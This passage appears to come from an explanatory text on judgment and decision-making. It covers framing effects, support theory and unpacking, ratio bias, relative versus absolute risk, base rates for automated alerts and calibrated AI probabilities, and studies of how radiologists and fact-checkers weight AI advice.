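Mandel also offered an explanation in which people may not be making a mistake. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. Someone who says "you need two witnesses", for example, would not object to three. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the sure option is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure option is worse than the gamble. It is then sensible to choose the sure option in the first case and reject it in the second.

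In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) describes an experiment that used a problem like the original, but about 600 people in a war zone. Participants also reported how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of these, 64% had read it as "at least" that number, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". Overall, 76% of participants had chosen the option that was better under their own reading of the options.

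When the sure option mentioned both the 200 and the 400, only 24% of participants read the number as "at least", and 59% read it as "exactly". When both options were described completely, the wording had no effect on choices.

The link between readings and choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because people reported their readings after they had chosen. Someone who had just taken the sure gain might say "at least 200" to justify that choice. In another experiment, Mandel ran a better test by adding the word "exactly" to change the reading. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure gain and 26% the sure loss, a difference of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a difference of 16 points. But each group had only about 38 people, and chance could explain the reduction.

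In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated this experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among 250 recent students, 63% chose the sure gain and 25% the sure loss, a difference about as large as Mandel had found without the word. Mandel disputed parts of the replication in a reply. Even so, the larger samples suggest that most of the effect remains when "exactly" rules out the reading "at least".

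### Complete and matched descriptions

Even with "exactly" added, the sure option in the disease problem mentions only survivors in one version and only deaths in the other, so the two versions differ in what they omit as well as in their wording. Earlier studies had usually found, as Mandel did, that the framing effect disappeared when both options were fully described.

To study the mismatch, DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, described each option by its good part, its bad part or both, which gives nine combinations for gains and nine for losses. Comparing every gain version with every loss version produces 81 possible framing effects, only one of which is the standard one. In nine of these comparisons the descriptions match, meaning that both versions mention the same parts of each option.

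DeKay and Dou studied 906 people recruited online and 521 students. They found that mismatches in how the options were described explained much of the variation in choices, but not all of it. A framing effect remained even when both options were described completely, though only 97 people took part in that comparison.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. The sample resembled the adult population in most respects but included too many people with degrees. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay randomized the order of the options, whereas the sure option had always come first in the earlier study. The table shows how often people chose the gamble, with the descriptions adapted to the original disease problem.

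| Descriptions | Gains | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| Both options complete | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Gains: "200 saved" or "2/3 chance none saved". Losses: "400 die" or "1/3 chance none die" | 11% | 82% | 71 points |
| Gains: "400 not saved" or "1/3 chance 600 saved". Losses: "200 do not die" or "2/3 chance 600 die" | 62% | 21% | −41 points |

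With complete options, the framing effect was less than half the standard size, but it was highly significant in a comparison of 477 people. It appeared whichever option came first, and in three of the four scenarios. Framing effects were also significant in seven of the nine matched comparisons. Most earlier studies had fewer than 100 participants who saw complete options, too few to detect a 10-point difference reliably, which may be why they found no effect.

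Changing which parts of the options are mentioned can strengthen or reverse the framing effect. In the gain version alone, the share of people who gambled ranged from 11% to 62%. Prospect theory does not predict these differences, because it does not specify how people value a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved". It allows for a framing effect even when the options are fully described, since "saved" and "die" could still suggest different reference points, but it does not explain why full descriptions should shrink the effect.

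The result is a more serious problem for the "at least" explanation. In a complete description, the two numbers add up to 600, so "200 saved" cannot mean more than 200 unless "400 not saved" means fewer than 400. A few people may still have read a number as "at least", as 24% of Mandel's participants did. But to produce the effect, they would have had to read the number of survivors that way in one version and the number of deaths that way in the other.

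The "at least" reading could still account for some of the 14 points that disappeared when the options were complete. DeKay scored each description by whether reading "at least" into it would make the option better or worse, and the scores predicted choices well. But the simplest version of this scoring makes the same predictions as scoring based on good and bad news, so its success does not favour Mandel's explanation. When DeKay allowed the two options to have different weights, the gamble's description counted for almost twice as much as the sure option's. To fit this result, Mandel's explanation would require "at least" readings to be more common for incomplete gambles, but Mandel had found them to be less common.

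Fuzzy-trace theory also fails to predict the 10-point difference. When the options are complete, some of the comparisons between "some" and "none" favour the sure option and others favour the gamble. They cancel out under both wordings, so the theory predicts no difference.

DeKay found one account that fits. In its simpler form, an option's description scores +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. The gamble's score minus the sure option's score predicts how attractive the gamble will be. In the standard problem, this difference is −1 for gains and +1 for losses. When the options are described completely, it is 0 for both, so this form also predicts no effect.

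DeKay then allowed "400 people will not be saved" to sound less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" to sound less good than "no people will die". The sure option's scores shrink by a factor f and shift towards the positive side for gains and the negative side for losses:

Gains: new score = f × old score + (1 − f)

Losses: new score = f × old score − (1 − f)

The best fit was f = 0.61. A complete sure option then scores +0.39 for gains and −0.39 for losses, while the gamble stays at 0. The predicted framing effect is 39% as large as the standard one, close to the 42% in the table. With this change, the model left no significant framing effect unexplained.

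DeKay had not planned this version before collecting the data, and chose the value of f to fit the choices. But the same value also removed the unexplained effect in the two earlier samples, which makes a lucky fit less likely. DeKay inferred from people's choices between programmes that they find the phrases with "not" milder, so the account still doesn't explain why they do.

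## How wording changes judged probability and risk

In the disease problem, people choose between a certain result and a gamble. Wording also changes how they judge a single figure, such as a treatment's success rate or the probability of one event. Some of these judgments involve no choice, so prospect theory, which describes how people choose, does not cover them.

### Success rates and failure rates

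Attribute framing means describing the same feature of something favourably or unfavourably. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, gives the example of ground beef described as "80% lean" or "20% fat". The term comes from Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth, who classified framing effects in 1998.

Ten years earlier, Levin and two other colleagues had found that people thought better of a medical treatment with a "50% success rate" than of one with a "50% failure rate". The number is the same in both, so only the word could have made the difference. Levin and Gaeth also found that consumers preferred beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat", but the label mattered less once they had tasted the meat. Wording may therefore influence people most when they have little other information.

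In the best-known medical study, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment and 34 are alive after five years, while the figures for radiation are 100 and 22. Others read the matching numbers of deaths, which are 10 and 66 for surgery and 0 and 78 for radiation. Surgery thus offers a better chance of long-term survival, but some patients die during treatment.

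In all three groups, people who read survival figures chose surgery more often than those who read mortality figures. Among the doctors, the shares were 84% and 50%. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) reported overall shares of 82% and 56%, so medical training did not reduce the effect. They suggested that avoiding a 10% risk of immediate death seems more important than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%.

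McNeil and colleagues also found that more people favoured surgery when they read average life expectancies than when they read the chances of being alive at various times. The two kinds of figure convey different facts, so this is not a pure framing effect. A patient who cares most about surviving the next few months has good reason to treat the two kinds of figure differently.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

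People who rate a treatment differently depending on whether its description says "survive" or "die" may be responding to real information that the wording conveys. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie called this information leakage. Suppose a new treatment saves more patients than doctors had expected. A doctor describing it may be more likely to mention the share who survive. A listener who knows this can infer from the word "survive" that the treatment is better than expected, and can sensibly rate it highly for that reason.

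This explanation works only if speakers choose their words in a regular way and listeners understand what the choice implies. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested both conditions in 2003 with a four-ounce cup containing two ounces of water. Speakers tended to call it "half full" if it had started empty and "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners who heard only the description correctly guessed whether the cup had started empty or full. Whether speakers described a treatment's results as survival or mortality also depended on what they were comparing the results with.

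These experiments show that people can make the inference from the wording, but not that it causes every attribute framing effect. The inference explains responses to the treatment with a 50% success rate better than it explains the results of the lung cancer study. McNeil and colleagues described both treatments in the same terms, so a hint that results were better than expected would apply to radiation as much as to surgery. An inference that is reasonable in conversation can mislead people in an experiment, because the researcher assigns the wording, so it carries no information about the treatment.

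### Support theory

Wording can also affect a probability when neither version sounds better or worse than the other. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

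P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, the strength of the evidence that the person finds for A as described. Suppose "natural causes" of death have a support of 58 and "unnatural causes" 42. The judged probability of a natural death is then 58 / (58 + 42), or 58%. If naming some natural causes raises their support to 70, the judged probability rises to 70 / (70 + 42), or 62.5%.

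Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities. Tversky and Koehler assumed that it never reduces support. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make those they had already considered more prominent.

In one experiment, people estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other participants gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes. These three categories include every natural death and do not overlap, but their probabilities add up to 73%.

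Under the formula, judged probabilities can total more than 100%. Suppose four possible outcomes each have a support of 3. Someone judging the first outcome compares it with "anything else", which should have a support of 9 but has only 6 because the person does not think of each alternative separately. The judged probability is 3 / (3 + 6), or 33%. Judging all four outcomes this way gives a total of 133%. With only two outcomes, the total is always 100% because each is the other's only alternative, so both calculations use the same two numbers.

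### Unpacking in medical judgments

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. In their first study, 59 junior doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

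The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the possibilities that category had covered. Both groups judged the same patient, but the doctors with the long list put the probability of gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% for those with the short list.

Redelmeier and colleagues suggested that the longer list reminded doctors of diseases or made them more prominent. Some doctors may have spread their probabilities across the available answers. Dividing 100% equally would give gastroenteritis 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one, close to the actual averages. But it would also give "none of the above" 33% on the short list, well below the actual 50%, so equal division can't be the full explanation.

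The second study described a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Fifty-two experienced doctors in Tel Aviv each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. They add up to 164%. Forgetting the other outcomes is a less likely cause here, because it is obvious that a patient may live for five years or for fifteen.

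People might overestimate the probability of whatever outcome a question mentions, perhaps because they assume nobody would ask about something improbable. To test this, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If being asked about an outcome were enough to inflate its judged probability, the total should have exceeded 100%. The doctors in Tel Aviv also knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had less reason to take the question as a hint.

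Noise could also explain part of the excess, but probably not all of it. Enke and Graeber proposed that people who are unsure may move their answers towards 50%. This would inflate the total for four outcomes but not for two, because one member of a pair would rise by as much as the other fell. To reach 164%, however, the doctors would have had to move 64% of the distance to 50%. No average could then be below 32%, but the average for dying in hospital was 14%. The total is uncertain because each group had only about 13 doctors, and its 95% confidence interval is 134% to 194%. Even if the total were 134%, no average could be below 17%, which is still above the observed 14%.

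A final study found that unpacking also affects decisions about patients' care. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with long-standing lupus, an immune disease, who had a fever and a headache. For half of them, the case ended by noting that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the others, the same sentence also listed a subdural haematoma (bleeding around the brain) and three other serious conditions. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. The students may have had a better reason to respond to the wording this time, because they could take the list as the case writer's opinion about which diagnoses deserved attention.

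### When more detail lowers a probability

Tversky and Koehler's assumption that unpacking never reduces support was wrong. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students short stories, including one about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

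All three questions are about the same event. Across seven such stories, the average answer was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an unlikely example such as horses. The questions also included the alternative (in Sarah's case, that she loved all pets), which made it harder to misread the question as being only about horses.

In another version, students memorised a list of words that included the unlikely examples before they answered the general question. Their average answer was 55%, about the same as without the list. An unlikely example such as horses therefore lowered the answer only when it was part of what the students were judging, not when they merely had it in mind.

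Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the examples instead of adding it up. In an experiment they cite, people read a description of Linda and judged her more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor". The second option includes the first, so it can't be less probable, but adding "realtor" lowers the average resemblance to Linda. People did not make this error when asked about a randomly selected American, for whom they had no description to compare with the two jobs.

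Later work found similar limits. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, 2004) found that naming typical examples again left judgments unchanged, while naming atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (*A note on superadditive probability judgment*) identified conditions in which the judged probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to less than 100%.

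Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that detail can also lower an event's judged probability by making its description harder to take in. People treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. The effect was strongest when the details would have come to mind anyway, so that listing them made the description longer without reminding people of anything.

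The choice of examples affects judged probability even when each example is equally typical. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some participants how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Other participants read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". In four experiments with 1,115 people, descriptions with varied examples were judged more probable overall. The researchers had expected this because cities from different parts of Europe should bring more of the continent to mind.

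These findings complicate Redelmeier and colleagues' advice that doctors break broad categories into specific possibilities and compare diagnoses at the same level of detail. Listing plausible alternatives can correct overconfidence in one diagnosis, but listing far-fetched ones could make the alternatives seem less likely than if the doctor had listed none.

### Numerators and denominators

A change of numbers can have the same effect as a change of words. In a 1994 study by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein, participants chose between two bowls of jelly beans and won $1 if they drew a red one. The small bowl had 1 red bean in 10, and the large bowl had a smaller proportion. When the large bowl had 9 red beans in 100, 61% of participants chose it at least some of the time, and 40% did so when it had 7 in 100. Those who chose it said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a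 better chance with more red beans.

Psychologists call this ratio bias or denominator neglect, because people pay too much attention to the number of red beans and too little to the total. In this game, choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 cost only one cent per draw on average, and choosing 7 in 100 cost three. *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) reviews earlier work and reports that larger rewards may reduce such choices but do not eliminate them.

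Kimihiko Yamagishi found a similar effect in judgments of danger. People rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the first rate is 12.86%, little more than half the second. The odd decimal in "24.14 out of 100" may have contributed to that result, but participants gave higher ratings with a denominator of 10,000 whatever the percentage.

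People partly adjust for the denominator when they judge a risk. Bonner and Newell describe a study by Pinto-Prades and others on the highest risk of death that people would accept from a medical treatment. The limit was 37.1% (about 37 deaths) for those who read deaths per 100 patients and 17.6% (176 deaths) for those who read deaths per 1,000. The second limit would have been about 37 deaths if participants had looked only at the number of deaths, and 371 if they had fully adjusted for the denominator. The actual increase was less than half of what full adjustment required.

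Bonner and Newell's own experiment replaced the denominator with a period of time. They asked 48 students in Sydney to rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25 twice, a week apart, once from deaths per day and once from deaths per year. Cancer, for example, was described as killing 100 Australians every day or 36,500 every year. The average rating was higher for yearly figures (14.5) than for daily ones (13.2), although earlier work had suggested that "every day" would make a danger feel closer and more threatening.

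The yearly version raised the rating for every cause, but not by much, considering that the numbers were about 365 times as large. The increase was half a point for cancer and just over three points for road accidents. A larger count therefore makes a risk seem greater on average, although 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures.

### Twenty patients out of a hundred

Stating a risk as a count instead of a percentage can change a decision, even when the risk is the same. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether a patient will harm someone after leaving hospital. In one experiment, clinicians decided whether to discharge a patient, Mr Jones. Of those who read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge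 him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act, 41% refused.

Denominator neglect cannot explain this result, because "20%" and "20 out of 100" contain the same numerator and denominator. Slovic and colleagues also found that "2 out of 10" made a patient seem much more dangerous than "20%", although 2 is smaller than 20. They attributed the difference to frightening images, since a count can lead readers to picture people committing violent acts, whereas a percentage describes a property of Mr Jones.

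The clinicians' own estimates also depended on the response scale. In an earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, forensic clinicians gave lower probabilities of violence when the scale offered more choices among small probabilities. A figure of 20% in a clinical report may therefore partly reflect the scale the clinician used. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of a 2019 study of jurors, recommends that expert witnesses present the risk of violence in several formats so that jurors do not overestimate it.

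Natural frequencies help in the screening problem because they remove most of the arithmetic. But Mr Jones's risk is already worked out, so stating it as a count only makes the violence easier to imagine.

Counts in a leaflet help a woman see that 80 of the 1,030 women with positive mammograms have cancer, but they may also worry her more than "7.8%" would. Writing the result as 8 out of 103 might worry her less, although the proportion is the same. A writer who wants readers to compare several risks can at least state them all with the same denominator.

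### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke over some period, and that a drug reduces this to 1 in 1,000. The relative risk reduction compares the change with the original risk:

(2 − 1) / 2 = 50%

The absolute risk reduction, the difference between the two risks, is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Doctors would therefore have to treat 1,000 people to prevent one stroke. The table compares these figures with those for a group at much higher risk.

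| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | People treated to prevent one stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 percentage points | 10 |

"The drug halves your risk" is true in both rows, but in the second row the drug prevents 100 times as many strokes per person treated. The relative figure leaves out the base rate, which readers need to work out how much the drug would help. "50% lower" and "1 in 1,000 fewer" are therefore equivalent descriptions only if the reader also knows the original risk. Someone more impressed by "50% lower" isn't necessarily violating description invariance, since they may reasonably have assumed that the original risk was higher.

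The 2011 Cochrane review that compared natural frequencies with probabilities also compared relative with absolute risk reductions. People judged the same reduction to be larger when it was given in relative terms, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by about 0.7. They understood the two formats about equally well.

The same arithmetic can exaggerate harms. If the drug raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the relative increase is 100%, but the absolute increase is again 1 in 1,000. For every 1,000 people who take it, the drug prevents one stroke and causes one serious bleed. A leaflet could truthfully state that the drug "halves the risk of stroke" and causes serious bleeding in "one extra person in 1,000", and most readers would probably think the benefit was much larger than the harm.

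## What an automated alert means when the target is rare

Like a relative risk, a hit rate leaves out the base rate. This matters most for automated systems that search many cases for something rare, such as a fraudulent payment or an early tumour. Suppose a system with a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are targets.

- Of the 100 targets, it flags 95 and misses 5.
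- Of the 99,900 other cases, it flags 1,998.

That makes 2,093 alerts, of which only 95, or about 4.5%, are right.

The system may still be worth having. Someone who checks only the flagged cases will find a target about once in every 22 checks, compared with once in every 1,000 for cases picked at random. Only 5 of the 97,907 cases without an alert are targets. There are 21 false alerts for every true one, so following up an alert is worthwhile if missing a target is more than 21 times as bad as checking a case unnecessarily.

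To make the alerts more reliable, designers would do better to reduce false positives than to catch the last few targets.

| Hit rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 100% | 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 80 | 200 | 29% |

Raising the threshold for an alert produces the kind of trade-off shown in the last row, where the system misses 15 more targets than in the first row but gives a tenth as many false alarms. Michael Bernstein, who studies AI in radiology at Brown University, told AJMC (2026) that hospitals should pay close attention to the threshold if they use AI to sort cases in settings where few patients have the disease, such as screening mammography.

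Alerts in real hospitals can be about as unreliable as those in the example. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems, so 1% to 14% of their alerts were right. The paper does not give the hit rates or base rates behind these figures, so the cause could be rare targets, poor detection or both. In the paper's own study, 25% of the weaker alerts and 66% of the stronger ones were right.

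The false alert rate is the share of alerts that are wrong. It differs from the false positive rate. In the worked example, the false alert rate is 95.5% and the false positive rate is 2%.

### When the number already includes the base rate

Some systems give each case a probability instead of a plain alert. If that probability is calibrated for the population in question, it already includes the base rate. Suppose a system gives certain payments a 30% probability of being fraudulent, and 30% of them do turn out to be fraudulent. A user who lowered that figure because only 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent would be counting the base rate twice. This would change the odds from 30:70 to 30:69,930, a probability of about 0.04%. A positive predictive value also includes the base rate.

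Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, describe one way to produce calibrated probabilities. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether each of about 42,000 statements was true, and calculated a raw score from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". They then sorted the scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. Of all the statements, 65% were true, so a calibrated figure of 50% is evidence that a statement is false, although a reader could easily think the AI had found no evidence either way.

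Combining such a figure with one's own judgement takes more care. If a doctor's estimate and a system's estimate are both calibrated, each includes the base rate, so multiplying the two sets of odds counts it twice. Dividing by the prior odds removes the extra copy:

combined odds = (doctor's odds × system's odds) / prior odds

Suppose a disease has a base rate of 5%. A doctor estimates its probability at 20% after examining the patient, and the system estimates 20% from a blood test. The combined odds are (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/19), or 19 to 16, which is a probability of 54%. This is higher than either estimate because each is four times the base rate and so counts as evidence for the disease. Without dividing by the base-rate odds, the answer would be 6%.

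The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. If the doctor and the system had both based their 20% on the same shadow on an X-ray, the system's estimate would add nothing, and the answer would stay at 20%.

### Using a model where the target is rarer

A probability that is calibrated in one population can be far too high in another. Developers often train a model on data with an unusually large share of targets, because it would otherwise have too few examples to learn from. Suppose half the training cases were targets, but the hospital that uses the model has a base rate of 5%, and the model gives a new case there a 90% probability.

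The model's odds are 90 to 10, or 9. The prior odds in the training data were 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 9. At the hospital the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19:

corrected odds = 9 × 1/19 ≈ 0.47

corrected probability = 0.47 / 1.47 ≈ 32%

More generally, the corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the new prior odds and divided by the prior odds in the training data. The table shows how far the same 90% falls as the target becomes rarer.

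| Base rate where the model is used | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

This correction works only if the proportion of targets is all that has changed. If the model was trained on patients with advanced tumours and the hospital is screening for early ones, the likelihood ratio will differ too. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that a designer can instead recalibrate the model by comparing its outputs with the true answers for a sample of cases. This avoids the assumption if the sample comes from the new population, but the sample must be large when targets are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even 10,000 cases would contain only about ten targets.

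### Advice from a model trained mostly on dengue

Users seldom know the mix of cases in a model's training data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how a badly skewed mix affects them. They asked 46 adults in the UK to decide from ten symptoms whether imaginary patients had the common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that the cold was the most prevalent human disease, influenza was common, and dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

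For each patient, participants chose a disease, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with each of two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers selected patients so that both models were right exactly half the time.

The table shows how many times participants chose dengue for every 100 times they chose the cold. The figures come from the study's regression results and exclude changes over the session.

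| Training data | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 63 | 50 |
| Mostly dengue | 70 | 110 |

Advice from the balanced model made participants less likely to choose dengue, and advice from the skewed model made them more likely to. As the session with the skewed model went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice for that patient, so the earlier advice had apparently influenced how they read the symptoms.

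Participants also resisted the skewed model. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the skewed one. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the skewed one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the systematic error and stopped relying on the model. Participants who remembered that dengue was very rare had good reason to distrust a model that kept diagnosing it.

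The evidence about base-rate neglect itself is weak, because the researchers inferred neglect from how often participants chose each disease, treating roughly equal choices as a sign of it. By that measure, participants neglected the difference in how common influenza and the cold are, but showed little neglect of dengue's rarity before seeing advice. However, dengue made up about a quarter of their first answers, a large share for a disease with six local cases on the continent.

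But those answers may not have been mistakes. The three diseases were about equally common among the patients in the balanced condition, so someone who ignored the stated base rates and went by symptoms could have done well. The researchers also asked for probability estimates, which would have measured neglect more directly, but left them out of the paper. They added the analysis of changes over the session after registering their plan. They also acknowledge that anchoring could explain part of the pattern.

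The balanced model was also unsuitable for use in Europe. Its training data implied that one patient in three had dengue, so by the correction above, its dengue probabilities would be far too high there.

### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

People over-rely on a system when they accept its suggestions without properly considering other relevant information. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that this is a form of base-rate neglect. They treat the suggestion as evidence that the user should combine with a prior probability using Bayes' rule.

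In this theory, a user can misjudge an alert by leaving out the base rate or by committing the inverse fallacy. For the rare target at the start of this section, the first mistake gives a 98% probability that the target is present after an alert, and the second gives 95%. The correct probability is 4.5%.

A common rule of thumb is that people should follow a system about as often as it is right, for example in 80% of cases if it is 80% accurate. Mikhaylova and colleagues object that this does not help people decide which 80% to follow. The rule is also hard to apply when nobody can check the outcome soon, as when an employer judges whether a candidate for a manager's job will stay for three years. Their theory at least provides a standard for reasoning in such cases, which is to start from how often managers in that field stay that long and adjust for what the system adds.

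Mikhaylova and colleagues have designed an interface based on this idea. The user first estimates the probability of a hypothesis without help. The system then shows its suggestion and how reliable it is, and calculates the posterior. The user can move a slider to see how a different prior would change it. Users enter the probability of the outcome rather than their confidence, because weak evidence can lower people's confidence without moving their prediction towards the base rate, as with the sketches of ninth-grade boys. The interface is still a prototype, and they report no test of whether it improves decisions.

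A later paper by the same team, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions and concluded that the same person may over-rely on a system in some cases and not in others. It also argues that making an AI more accurate could worsen over-reliance. The rare-target example shows how this might happen. If the hit rate rose from 95% to 99%, a user who mistook it for the probability that an alert is right would become more confident, but the share of alerts that are right would rise only from 4.5% to 4.7%.

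One difficulty for the theory is that neglecting the base rate leads people to trust an alert too little when the target is common, as with the witness who names the larger cab company. A good test would therefore vary the base rate and check whether over-reliance turns into under-reliance as the target becomes more common. The theory also has to explain why people in several large experiments gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

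### Radiologists who underweight the AI

The most detailed evidence of underweighting comes from radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 of them to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

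The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history improved accuracy by about 4%.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of Grether's model:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

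The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI's prediction (b) and 0.88 for the radiologists' own reading (d), where 1 is full weight. The radiologists also behaved as if the two were independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

In the earlier example, the disease has a base rate of 5% and both estimates are 20%. A radiologist with these weights would answer 31%. The correct answer is 54% if the estimates are independent and 20% if the AI has only repeated what the radiologist saw, so 31% is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

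Underweighting alone would have made the AI less helpful, but not harmful. Treating the predictions as independent can do harm, because it can move an estimate in the wrong direction. On its own, an AI probability of 40% is evidence for a condition with a lower base rate, but a radiologist who has already seen the X-ray may need to lower their estimate after seeing that probability. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the researchers calculated that they should have lowered them. Average accuracy barely changed because accuracy fell when the AI gave intermediate probabilities and rose when it gave a condition a very low probability.

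These weights describe the group as a whole. Individual radiologists varied a good deal, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it.

### Fact-checkers and guesses about age

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues avoids some of these complications. The participants were ordinary adults, who learned what share of the statements was true and that the AI's probabilities were calibrated. They could also look things up and earned more for accurate answers.

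In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements true or false with the AI's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. When the AI was confident, with a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. But their own judgment helped when the AI was uncertain. When its probability was 50%, and so no guide to the answer, they were right 62% of the time.

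Their main problem was overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. The researchers' model suggests that people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave their own information too much, whereas in the radiology study people gave the AI's predictions too little. Both studies had to infer people's private information from their answers, and the fact-checking researchers had not registered this part of their analysis in advance. The disagreement about the cause is therefore less firm than the shared finding that people followed the AI too little.

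A second stage tested a remedy in which the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people judged the rest with its help. Under this arrangement, 74.9% of decisions were right, compared with 72.3% when people judged every case with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them made almost no difference, as 74.7% of all decisions were right without it.

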